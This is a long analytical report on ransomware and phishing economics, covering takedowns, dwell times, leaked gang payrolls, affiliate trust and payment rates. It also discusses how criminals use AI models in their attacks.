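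APWG's own figures show the drop. It counted 619,060 phishing sites in March 2023, and its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* (2023) shows the monthly count falling to 306,847 by June. But the count had grown by 37% between November and March, after ChatGPT's release, and the first quarter of 2023 set a quarterly record of 1,624,144 sites. Despite the drop, the whole year set an annual record of almost five million, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024).

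A misprint in APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2023* (2023) makes the increase look even larger. The report gives 888,585 sites for the last quarter of 2022, which would make the rise to the record quarter 83%. That number is the total of the monthly counts for the last quarter of 2021, in *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2021* (2022). The correct figure is 1,350,037, from *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022*, so the rise was 20%.

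ChatGPT probably did not cause that rise. The APWG also counts the different subject lines in the phishing emails it receives, and these fell from 77,469 in November to 40,742 in March. If criminals had been using ChatGPT to write many new emails, the number of subject lines should have risen. The comparison is imperfect because the APWG received unusually many emails in late 2022, but it gives no sign of a surge in newly written ones.

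#### How much of the drop Freenom explains

The APWG attributes the drop only "in part" to Freenom, and the company's market share suggests that the part was fairly small. Losing 14% of phishing, with nothing replacing it, would explain a little over a quarter of a 50% fall. Freenom's share may have been higher just before it closed. It had over 60% of the phishing domains under country codes in November 2022, and country codes had 39% of all phishing domains over Interisle's study year, so its share may have been about 23%, which would still explain less than half of the fall.

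Interisle combines the APWG's reports with those of three other providers and removes duplicates by its own method. Its quarters also start a month later than the APWG's, but the APWG's monthly counts can be added up to cover the same periods. The last figure in Interisle's column comes from the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* statistics, which Interisle publishes.

| Period | APWG | Interisle |
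|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to January 2023 | 1,405,219 | 564,592 |
| February to April 2023 | 1,726,243 | 382,422 |
| May to July 2023 | 1,015,713 | 462,293 |

Interisle's and the APWG's phishing figures moved in opposite directions after Freenom stopped registrations. Interisle's fell by a third right away, then recovered almost half of the loss. The APWG's kept rising for months and fell in May, after Freenom's domains had nearly disappeared from Interisle's phishing data. The APWG attributes the delay to phishers using up domains they already held until mid-2023. Netcraft's *Impact of Freenom halting registrations on cybercrime* dates the halt to March rather than January, which would fit a later fall better.

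The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Trends May July 2023* reports that phishing domains under .us, .ru and .cn, which Freenom didn't run, fell by 64%, 39% and 23% in the May-to-July quarter, so something besides Freenom was also reducing the numbers.

Changes in reporting could explain part of the fall. The APWG received only a little more than half as many emails in June 2023 as in April, and its count of sites fell by almost the same proportion. Either less phishing or less reporting would produce that pattern. OpSec Security, an APWG member, independently saw fraud decrease that spring, so at least some of the fall was probably real. Reporting did become a problem later. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2024* (2024) warns that some large email providers had begun to block users from forwarding phishing emails to the APWG, so the low counts since then are hard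 to compare with those of early 2023.

#### Where the phishers went

Phishers who lost their free domains had cheap alternatives. Domains with new generic endings such as .top and .live sometimes cost as little as $0.99. According to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024*, 25% of phishing domains had these new endings in the year to April 2023, and 42% did the following year. Other phishers opened accounts with services that give each customer a free address under the service's own domain. These addresses accounted for 24% of phishing attacks in the 2024 study, up from 16%.

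Interisle's annual count of phishing attacks rose from 1.85 million in the year to April 2023 to just under 1.9 million the next year and 1.96 million the year after, according to its *Phishing Landscape 2025*. By this measure, the closure interrupted phishing for a few months.

Identity checks may prevent more malicious registrations than higher prices do. Interisle found few or no maliciously registered domains under the country codes of Hungary, New Zealand and Finland, where registrants must prove their identity, incorporation or link to the country. The American code, .us, also requires a link to the country, but criminals registered more than 20,000 phishing domains under it in a year, so enforcement seems to matter more than the rule. Strict registries may also just divert phishers to lax ones, which are common. *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026) reports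 that security providers have already blocklisted 10% of all generic domains registered in 2025.

#### Whether writing emails was the bottleneck

Freenom's closure only weakly supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's inference, even if it caused the whole drop in phishing. The drop would then show that making domains more expensive reduces attacks. It would rule out a role for email writing only if domains limited the number of attacks so tightly that cheaper writing could not have increased it. If phishers instead respond to their total costs, both domains and writing could matter.

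Lukošiūtė and Swanda name slow adoption as another possible explanation, and it is a more serious problem for their argument. Few phishers may have used ChatGPT in 2023, in which case the missing surge is weak evidence of what AI can do for them. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* supports this view. The company, which sells phishing training, found that until late 2025 AI wrote between 1% and 4% of the threats its users reported. The share jumped to 56% in December 2025 and was 40% in January 2026.

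That jump is a better test than ChatGPT's release. The APWG's count fell by 4% in the last quarter of 2025, then rose over the next two quarters to 1,069,681, still a third below the record of early 2023. Interisle's count, published in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, is much higher than it used to be, at 1,450,117 attacks from May to July 2026. But it had already reached about 1.35 million in the same months of 2025, before the jump in Hoxhunt's data. A large increase in AI-written email therefore came with at most a modest increase in phishing sites.

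So Lukošiūtė and Swanda are probably right that writing did not limit the number of attacks, though the later data support this better than the Freenom case does. Neither count measures how many people each site deceives. If AI-written emails fool more recipients, the harm could grow while the number of sites stays the same.

### What happens after a seizure

Freenom's closure removed a supplier of domains. Police more often seize the criminals' own sites and servers. The best measurements of the effect come from seizures of booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. Customers pay from a few dollars a month and need no technical skill.

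In December 2018, the FBI took down 15 booter sites, which sell DDoS attacks. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like. They found that the takedown reduced attack traffic only temporarily, and that one booter was soon running again under a new domain.

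Ben Collier and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre studied the same operation in *Booting the Booters*, also from 2019. They fitted a statistical model to five years of attack records to separate the effect of police action from trends and seasons. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after the operation. Attacks had also fallen for 13 weeks after an earlier intervention, when HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised, even though no websites were seized.

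A larger international operation began in December 2022, with a second wave of seizures in 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), another Cambridge study, combines several sets of attack records with data on visits to the notices police placed on the seized domains. About half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second returned, typically within two days. But their new domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for about six weeks at most, and the second had little effect.

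Setting up a new website took one day, but winning back customers took six weeks. A booter depends on strangers finding it, whereas a ransomware crew doesn't need the public to find the server it uses to control malware, so losing a domain may delay it by only a day.

Operation Endgame, a series of European-led police actions, targets the malware that ransomware crews use to get into victims' computers. In May 2024, police took down more than 100 servers and 2,000 domains and arrested four people. Bumblebee, one of the malware families targeted, reappeared that October. A second round in May 2025 took down about 300 servers and 650 domains, and the security company Zscaler saw a new version of one target, DanaBot, about six months later. A third round, in November 2025, took down more than 1,000 servers. Bumblebee and DanaBot took much longer to reappear than the booters, which took one or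 two days, perhaps because the malware operators had to rebuild a network of infected computers. But a new version of the malware shows only that a recovery has started, and the number of servers seized measures police effort rather than the fall in attacks.

Recovery can also be partial. In early 2026, Microsoft reported that Tycoon2FA, a service that supplies phishing tools, had moved to new hosts and changed how it registered domains, but had not regained all of its previous capabilities.

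### The work of keeping it running

Criminals have to rebuild their infrastructure themselves, and much of the work is dull. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier and colleagues used interviews and messages from forums and chat channels to study the people who run booters and similar services. These operators spend most of their time maintaining servers, replacing accounts that providers have closed, and answering customers' complaints. The work resembles a low-paid office job with some risk of arrest, and some people quit because they are bored or exhausted. The paper suggests that police can exploit this. Even a seizure that an operator can reverse in a day adds a day of tedious work, and repeated seizures may wear people out.

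AI could take over much of this work. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that criminals are automating whole phishing operations, not just the emails. The security company Huntress saw a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing, which tricks people into approving an attacker's login, from the second half of 2025 to the first four months of 2026. Strutt and Piscitello found that the AI site-building tools some companies offer with free hosting can produce near-copies of a company's pages, including working login forms.

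Automation would weaken the strategy of wearing operators out, because software can take over the tedious work of replacing servers. It would do less to offset the other effects of a seizure. A booter that loses 80% of its visitors still has to win them back, and someone whose name appears on a seized server's payment records is still at risk of arrest. AI can help forge documents for an identity check but can't make a supplier accept a sanctioned customer's payment.

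Attackers who want to use AI also need access to a model. Axios notes that cybercriminals generally lack the money and computing power to use the most advanced systems. Like a cloud provider, an AI company can ask for identification, keep records of what the customer does and close the account. Some criminals steal access instead. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using keys stolen from customers to enter its Azure OpenAI service and reselling the access. A crew can avoid the AI companies by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but then it has to buy or rent the hardware.

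## Staying inside the network and keeping a crew together

Once a crew has access and servers, it has to stay in the victim's network until it has what it came for. To do that, it often needs a working server for its backdoor to contact, behaviour ordinary enough that nobody investigates, and a second way in, in case defenders find the first. The difficulty depends mostly on how long the crew has to stay.

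### How long extortion takes

The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first access and the move to a second machine. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a crew that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

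Most cases take longer. Dwell time is the number of days an attacker spends in a network before anyone detects the intrusion. The medians below come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which is based on investigations by Google's incident-response business in 2025, and Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases up to October 2025.

| Cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Sophos, all cases | 3 days |
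| Mandiant, ransomware the attackers announced | 5 days |
| Mandiant, all ransomware | 9 days |
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days |

Sophos' cases are shorter partly because most came from customers whose networks it already monitored. The five-day figure is the best guide to how long a crew needs, because in those cases the attackers chose when to reveal themselves, usually with a ransom note. Attackers revealed themselves in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases.

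Sophos also found that attackers typically went after Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network, 3.4 hours after getting in. Data theft came about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. Defenders who react once the attack is detected may still prevent encryption, but they are too late to stop extortion over the stolen data.

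A simple model shows why a few days and a few months are such different problems. If defenders have the same chance h of finding the attacker each day, then

chance of lasting t days = (1 - h)^t.

If h is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, an attacker has a 95% chance of lasting one day, 63% of lasting nine days, and 0.2% of lasting 122 days. For an even chance of lasting 122 days, the attacker must reduce h to about 0.6%, compared with 7.4% for nine days. Speed can substitute for stealth. An attacker who needs nine days can raise the chance of lasting that long from 63% to just under 80% by halving the daily risk, and can get about the same chance of success by finishing in half the time.

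Persistence is therefore a minor bottleneck for slow crews and a much smaller one for crews that finish in a day. Akira, the ransomware Mandiant saw most often in 2025, fits this pattern because it has no persistence mechanism of its own and depends on an operator or another tool to start it.

Access brokers have a stronger reason to avoid losing access, because they must keep it until they find a buyer. Some groups now avoid the wait by working directly with a partner, who installs the second group's malware during the original infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group can use the foothold whenever it likes, according to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*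 (2026), so ransomware does not necessarily follow within seconds. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of investigations.

CrowdStrike links the faster breakouts to AI, but other investigators have found little evidence for this. In a year of cases, Sophos' responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the target reported. Mandiant saw criminals use AI for research, deception and writing malware, but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The 22-second hand-off came from a closer business arrangement between criminals, which requires them to trust each other.

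### Conti and Black Basta at work

The leaked Conti messages include a monthly budget, with payroll, for the part of the organisation that a manager called "mango" ran. He sent it to the group's leader, and Gray and colleagues reproduce it.

| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
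| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |

The total budget was $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. Managers could earn far more. Gray and colleagues traced $1.2 million to addresses apparently owned by a manager called "tramp" and $470,000 to mango's, though both counts are incomplete.

Conti recruited on criminal forums and on ordinary Russian job sites, where it advertised for programmers, web developers and system administrators. Some recruits did not know who they were working for. They asked why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name the employer, and a recruiter told one developer that the company tested the security of big clients. Hiring this way widened the pool of candidates, but managers had to keep up the deception. Brian Krebs, a journalist who read the same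 messages, found high turnover and burnout among low-level staff, so Conti had to recruit constantly.

Discontent also led to leaks. In August 2021, a disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials and the addresses of some of its attack servers. The group's internal messages were leaked six months later, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Salaries made up $21.9 million, or 70%, of the $31.2 million in expenses that Gray and colleagues traced, so staff were the bottleneck of Conti's central organisation in the cost sense. Pay for Mango's 81 people over twenty months, roughly the period of the leak, comes to only $2.9 million, so most of the salary money went to other teams and better-paid people.

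Gray and colleagues compare these expenses with $77.9 million in ransoms and conclude that Conti was highly profitable. But much of that money belonged to affiliates. If Conti kept 20%, its most common share, it received only about $15.6 million, half its expenses. The traced ransoms are probably incomplete, since Chainalysis found $180 million for 2021 alone. At the same split, Conti would have received $36 million of that and its affiliates $144 million. The affiliates who broke into networks therefore probably cost much more than all of Conti's salaried staff, although their share also paid for their risk and any access they had bought.

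In February 2025, someone published about 200,000 internal messages from Black Basta, a group with several former Conti members. The messages run from September 2023 to September 2024. Much of the group's daily work was routine. Members tried stolen logins on companies' remote-access systems, looked up potential victims on the business database ZoomInfo, adjusted malware that antivirus products had begun to catch, and phoned employees while posing as technical support.

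They also used ChatGPT to write formal letters in English, rephrase text, find errors in code, translate malware from one programming language to another and gather information about victims, according to an analysis by the security company Trellix. All of these uses helped existing members with work they already did. Trellix also found that Black Basta took about a year to develop a replacement for QakBot, a malware network the group had relied on until police took it down in August 2023. Today's coding models could probably shorten such a project considerably.

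They would not have prevented the group's decline. By the time of the leak, Black Basta had been mostly inactive for weeks because of internal conflicts, and some members had reportedly taken ransoms without providing working decryption tools.

### How many LockBit affiliates got paid

A leaked payroll covers a group's employees but not its affiliates, who earn only when a victim pays. The best data on affiliates come from LockBit, whose systems police infiltrated in early 2024. *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, from Britain's National Crime Agency, gives figures for the 194 affiliates who had used the service by February of that year. Affiliates build an attack by generating a copy of the ransomware to use against a victim.

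| Stage reached | Affiliates | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 100% |
| Built an attack | 148 | 76% |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the "up to 114" affiliates who, according to the agency, never made any money. Many of them had paid thousands of dollars to join.

LockBit clearly had no trouble finding applicants, but it had more trouble finding people who could obtain a ransom. Of the 114 affiliates who failed to obtain one, 75 never reached a negotiation and 39 negotiated without getting paid. Better technical help could benefit the 75 most. If AI had helped all of them reach a negotiation, and they had then succeeded as often as those who did negotiate (80 out of 119), about 50 more affiliates would have earned a ransom, an increase of 63%.

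That is close to an upper limit. Some of the 75 may have joined only weeks before the police arrived, and others may have lost interest or worked mainly with another group. Ransoms would probably also have grown by less than the number of paid affiliates, because beginners are unlikely to attack as many large companies as experienced crews.

### Partners who cannot sue each other

An affiliate can carry out a successful attack and still lose the money to the operator. In February 2024, an affiliate of the group ALPHV, or BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. The company's owner paid about $22 million. The affiliate, who used the name "notchy", then complained on the forum RAMP that ALPHV had closed his account and kept everything. ALPHV's operators posted a police seizure notice on their website, but the police agencies it named had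 not seized the site. The operators had staged the takedown and left, which criminals call an exit scam.

The operator's temptation is easy to write down. Let R be the ransom, a the operator's agreed share and F the value of staying in business. An honest operator gets aR + F, and a cheat gets R and no future income. Cheating pays when

(1 - a)R > F.

If the operator's share is the usual 20%, it can steal the affiliate's $320,000 from a $400,000 ransom, but any successful operator expects to earn more than that by staying in business. With a $22 million ransom, it can steal $17.6 million. ALPHV's future was also uncertain, since the FBI had seized some of its sites two months earlier. Reputation therefore protects affiliates in ordinary cases, but not when a ransom is exceptionally large or the operator expects to close soon. Police pressure can cause the second condition by reducing F.

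Criminals have partial substitutes for a court. Forums hear complaints and ban members who refuse to pay, and in 2020 the group REvil deposited $1 million in bitcoin on one forum to show affiliates that it had money. Contracts can also reduce the need for trust. RansomHub, which started around the time of the ALPHV scam, let affiliates collect the ransom themselves and pass on 10%. The operator then had to trust the affiliate, but only for a tenth of the ransom, rather than the nine tenths the affiliate would have risked if the operator had collected it.

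Operation Cronos, the police action against LockBit in February 2024, targeted the trust between the group and its affiliates. The National Crime Agency took over LockBit's leak site and the system affiliates used to build their attacks, and obtained the group's source code and its information on affiliates. Police then used the leak site to announce what they had obtained. In May they named LockBit's leader, known as LockBitSupp, as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

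LockBit had a new leak site running within a week, but it struggled more to get its affiliates back. The National Crime Agency counted 69 active affiliates in May. BleepingComputer, a security news site, describes this as a drop from 194 as members lost trust in the leadership. But the 194 includes everyone who had used the service over a long period, and some had probably stopped before the operation, so the real fall was smaller. Revenue is better evidence, and *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that it fell by almost 80%.

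Analyst1's *LockBit Takedown & Operation Cronos* explains that the police targeted LockBit's brand because an operator needs a strong one to attract affiliates, who bring in the revenue. Duo's *One Month Post-Disruption, LockBit's Reputational Damage Key* quotes Trend Micro researcher Christopher Boyton, who thought that undermining the business model had a far greater cumulative effect than a technical takedown. The reputational and technical effects are hard to separate, because the police could embarrass LockBit only after breaking into its systems. LockBitSupp had also damaged his own reputation before the operation. In January 2024, two major forums banned him after an access broker complained of not getting paid.

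In 2025 a hacker broke into LockBit's new panel and published its database, which shows what kind of affiliates the group could still attract. Castaño and colleagues found 75 user accounts in it. LockBit had labelled 62 of them "newbie" and five "verified". Judging by their usernames, at least seven people had stayed on from before Cronos. LockBit was also selling entry to a lower tier for $777. Over about four months, the payment addresses in its chats with victims received 6.8 bitcoin, worth roughly $600,000, a small sum for a group that had once led the market.

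The affiliates could move to other groups. In one of the leaked chats, a victim of RansomHub was confused to find himself dealing with LockBit. The affiliate explained that he had changed groups and brought the victim's data with him. Mandiant found that the total number of victims on leak sites rose in 2025 despite the decline of LockBit and ALPHV, while Qilin and Akira became the largest brands. Distrust can therefore destroy a brand without removing many of the people who carry out attacks.

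By late 2026 the market had fragmented further. In the third quarter, no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. The Gentlemen had that share, and so did "lone wolves", attackers who work without a brand. A year earlier, Akira alone accounted for 23% of ransomware incidents in Sophos' cases. The two companies have different clients, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Exit scams and police infiltration give affiliates good reason to avoid depending on one operator. Data-theft extortion lets them work independently, because an attacker who encrypts nothing doesn't need an operator's malware. AI could also be making independence easier, but these market shares don't measure its effect.

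### The 3AM case

In September 2026, an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM attacked a British school and then moved on to others in the same organisation. The case shows more closely how a criminal may divide work with a model. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* reconstructs the intrusion for the security company Bitdefender, which had not investigated a case like it before.

The main evidence is timing. Across nine retries, the attacker tried again 40 to 101 seconds after a command failed, regardless of how much of the command had changed. In one sequence, the attacker repeated a command unchanged after 41 seconds, altered one part of it 49 seconds later, and 47 seconds after that replaced it with a complete rewrite that used a different Windows tool. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small edit. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task. Just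 before that sequence, the commands were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, which looks like someone reading the results and deciding what to do next.

The commands had other signs of being written by a language model. The attacker tried to contact the victim's backup software in a way that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation, as a model might when it generates commands without referring to the documentation. The scripts also labelled their own output and came in numbered revisions. Baciu infers that a person chose the steps while a model handled the retries.

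Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it does not know which model the attacker used, where it ran, or whether a person was copying commands and error messages back and forth. Forty seconds is long enough for a person to do that copying. The timing is therefore good evidence that a person didn't write the retries, but weaker evidence that an agent ran them by itself.

### Whether AI replaces the crew or speeds it up

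The 3AM case fits the view that AI speeds up an existing crew. A human still chose what to do, and the encryption program came from an established group. The model directly saved only a little time. All nine retries took at most 15 minutes, so if a person had needed ten minutes for each, the model saved a little over an hour in a kind of attack that typically lasts days. Freeing the affiliate's attention may matter more, because an affiliate who can leave the error messages to a model can work on another victim at the same time.

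The argument that AI could replace crew members is that models are now good at a lot of the programming, testing and reverse engineering that criminals used to hire people to do. These jobs made up much of Conti's payroll. The Gentlemen's AI-built control panel and the AI-run JADEPUFFER attack also suggest that crews could become smaller, although both still involved people.

An operator would want fewer people mainly to keep more of the ransoms and rely on fewer partners, not to save on wages. Mango's 81 staff cost about $1.8 million a year, around 1% of the ransoms Chainalysis attributed to Conti in 2021, while affiliates took perhaps 80%. An operator whose agents could do an affiliate's work would keep that share, and an affiliate who could build their own ransomware and portal would keep the operator's 20%. Both would also have fewer partners who could cheat them, leak their messages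 or help the police.

Attackers therefore have a strong incentive to replace partners with AI, especially for the skilled intrusion work that AI companies test their models on. The evidence so far mostly shows smaller technical teams and faster work within crews. A new attacker working alone with a capable model would still lack the contacts to launder money and the reputation that makes a victim believe the promises in a ransom note.

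## Negotiating and getting paid

A crew that has encrypted a company's systems or copied its files has spent money but not yet earned any. It gets paid only if the victim decides that the crew's promises are worth the ransom.

### When a victim should pay

The criminals offer a key that unlocks the encrypted files, silence about the stolen ones, or both. Let L be the loss the victim avoids if they keep their word, q the chance that they do, R the ransom, and K the legal and reputational cost of paying. In purely financial terms, the victim should pay when

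qL > R + K.

The highest ransom worth paying is therefore qL - K.

L is smaller than the total damage because payment undoes only part of it. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Recovery cost these organisations $1.7 million on average, excluding any ransom. A decryption key reduces that bill only by the value of the extra time and lost files that restoring from backups would have involved. The figures below are invented.

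| Situation | Loss avoided (L) | Chance of delivery (q) | Cost of paying (K) | Highest ransom worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files encrypted, no usable backups | $2,000,000 | 90% | $100,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Files encrypted, good backups | $300,000 | 90% | $100,000 | $170,000 |
| Files stolen, nothing encrypted | $500,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $150,000 |

The last row assumes that a leak would do $2 million of damage, of which $1.5 million comes from notifying customers, dealing with regulators and defending lawsuits. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) argues that paying does not remove the duty to notify and does little to prevent lawsuits, so L excludes those costs.

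If the invented crew from the first section demands its usual $400,000, only the victim without backups should pay. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) describes the same pattern among real victims, who are more willing to pay when the attackers have destroyed their backups and they have no other way to recover. Governments can also raise K through sanctions, which GuidePoint says significantly limit what LockBit can earn from American victims.

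### How a negotiation proceeds

The criminals first have to decide how much to demand. GuidePoint finds that they commonly look up the victim in business databases such as ZoomInfo and Crunchbase. The median demand in Sophos' survey was $698,000.

The criminals then prove what they hold. The Hacker News' *U.S. Government Entity Paid Kairos $1 Million in Data-Theft Extortion Case* (2026) describes a leaked negotiation in which the group Kairos supplied proof-of-theft files and received about $1 million for not publishing the rest. The researcher who studied the case found no sign that Kairos had ever encrypted anything. A crew that has encrypted files can prove it is able to restore them by unlocking a few. Meanwhile, the victim checks its backups and tries to work out what the criminals took, since both affect how much it should pay.

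In Sophos' survey, 51% of the organisations that paid negotiated the price down. A forum complaint translated by the security company Gurucul shows how far a price can move. An affiliate of Qilin, one of the largest groups, had attacked 14 organisations in six weeks and demanded $500,000 from one of them. The affiliate then agreed with Qilin's support staff on $200,000, and the complaint also mentions an offer of $60,000. After that, Qilin lost contact and the chat supposedly disappeared. The affiliate wanted about $48,000 in compensation, 80% of the $60,000. Qilin said that only two deals in 20 end in payment anyway.

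Some groups also pressure victims outside the negotiation chat. The incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that attackers have contacted victims' employees and customers. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a gang calling itself Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters threatens executives and their families and "swats" them by making false emergency calls to send armed police to their homes. An expert on the gang advises victims to refuse to pay and then stop talking, because any further engagement encourages more harassment.

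Victims also have to trust the negotiators they hire. *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims* (Waqas, 2026) reports that federal investigators suspect an American negotiator of helping to operate an extortion site used to pressure nearly 100 organisations. A negotiator who works for both sides could tell the criminals the most a client is prepared to pay.

### Why silence is a weaker promise than a key

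A victim can test a decryption key, and once its systems are running again, it needs nothing more from the criminals. A promise to delete stolen files is harder to rely on because the victim cannot verify it, the criminals can easily keep copies, and the promise has to hold for as long as the files could do harm. If the files had a 10% chance of leaking each year, the chance of them staying private for five years would be only 59%.

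For years, advisers reasoned that a large group would keep its promises because it needed to protect its reputation. Coveware recalls that many legal and incident-response professionals recommended paying LockBit on this basis. In Operation Cronos, British police found that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid. LockBit's reputation had depended only on what victims could see, so the group had little reason to delete the data as long as it didn't leak.

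Extortionists who intend to keep stolen data secret can still fail to do so. In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole customer records through Klue, a company that supplies information about competitors. Someone reportedly paid for the data's deletion, but a separate criminal group had the victims' names and samples of the data. Coveware notes that the leaked chats of Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep their cases private. The security company Proofpoint found that 22% of British organisations that paid faced further extortion, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

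Victims with a lot to lose still sometimes pay for silence. A law firm whose clients' secrets are at stake has a much larger L than a manufacturer whose staff list was stolen, and a large L can make up for a low q. Coveware attributes much of the jump in the average payment it recorded in the second quarter of 2026 to law firms paying Silent Ransom Group.

### How often victims pay

Coveware has the longest series of payment rates, based on the cases it handles. Reed (2023) gives the 2019 rate and ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025) gives the early 2024 rate, both citing Coveware. The 2025 figures are from Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025).

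| Quarter | Share of victims who paid | Share when attackers only stole data | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2019 | 85% | – | – | – |
| Q4 2022 | 37% | – | – | – |
| Q1 2024 | 28% | – | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% | $140,000 | $376,941 |
| Q2 2026 | a new record low | 15% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | slightly higher | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

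The long fall in payment rates is much too large to be due to chance, but recent changes may not be. Coveware's sector and company-size percentages for the second quarter of 2026 are all consistent with a sample of 99 cases. If a fifth of 99 victims pay, chance alone can easily move the payment rate by eight percentage points in either direction, and the median payment is calculated from about 20 payments. The 167% rise in the median between the last two quarters is therefore weak evidence that ransoms are growing. Coveware treats the latest small increase in payment rates as normal variation.

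#### Chainalysis's totals

Ransom payments tracked by Chainalysis peaked at $1.25 billion in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands*. Chainalysis now estimates that payments fell 8%, from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million in 2025, while the number of victims criminals claimed rose by 50%.

That 8% compares the first estimate for 2025 with a revised estimate for 2024. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813.55 million, so first estimates barely changed, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments. Ransom income was probably flat, even though attackers claimed 50% more victims.

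The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose from $12,738 to $59,556, but is still well below Coveware's median. Chainalysis can see payments by small businesses that would never hire a specialist firm like Coveware.

#### What the 28% is a share of

Chainalysis reports that the "share of ransoms paid" may have fallen to a record low of 28% in 2025. It does not define the share, but links the fall to growth in the number of victims listed by the tracking service eCrime.ch. The figure seems to compare payments found on the blockchain with attacks claimed on leak sites.

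If so, the figure is not the share of extorted victims who paid. Criminals often leave victims who pay quickly off the leak site, so the claims may omit many payers. Some claims are false or repeated, and Arete saw several groups reposting old victims in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the earlier figures in the series as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023 and 63.8% for 2024. Coveware's rate had already fallen to 37% by late 2022, so the two companies must be measuring different things.

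The 50% rise in claims explains only part of the sudden drop in the share from 63.8% to 28% in 2025. If the number of payments had stayed the same, the share would have fallen to about 43%. To reach 28%, the number of payments would also have had to fall by about a third. That is possible, because the typical payment grew, but a change in how criminals post claims could have contributed.

GuidePoint compares the number of payments to individual ransomware groups with the number of victims they claim, using blockchain data from the tracing company TRM Labs. In the first half of 2025, it identified 65 payments to Qilin, which claimed 326 victims. A year later it found 43 payments and 659 claimed victims, so the ratio of payments to claimed victims fell from 20% to 6.5%. Undiscovered payments would raise both ratios. The fall suggests that Qilin doubled its attacks without earning more, perhaps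 because less experienced affiliates carried out many of them.

#### Why surveys find higher rates

In Sophos' survey, 48% of organisations with encrypted data paid. Proofpoint's global figure for extorted organisations is 54%.

Part of the gap arises because Sophos' payment rate covers only victims whose data was encrypted. Attackers encrypted data in only 56% of the attacks in its survey, so victims who had data encrypted and paid made up about 27% of all organisations attacked. This figure is close to Coveware's rate partly by coincidence. Coveware confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten cases in the third quarter of 2025, so about 23% of its clients with encrypted data must have paid, half of Sophos' rate for similar victims.

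The rest of the gap probably comes from who is in each sample. Coveware's clients have hired a firm that is openly sceptical of paying, and many also have specialist lawyers. Survey respondents include organisations that dealt with the criminals alone. The mix of sectors also matters. In Sophos' survey, 72% of state and local governments paid but only 32% of retailers did. Selection could also narrow the gap, since a victim that easily restores its files may never call Coveware.

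A crew's profits depend on what share of all its intrusions, including those where the victim ignores the ransom note, end in payment. Surveys that count only encrypted or extorted organisations will overstate this share. Jamie MacColl of RUSI told The Record, in *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, that criminals who succeed 20% of the time can still make tens of millions of dollars.

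### What refusals cost a crew

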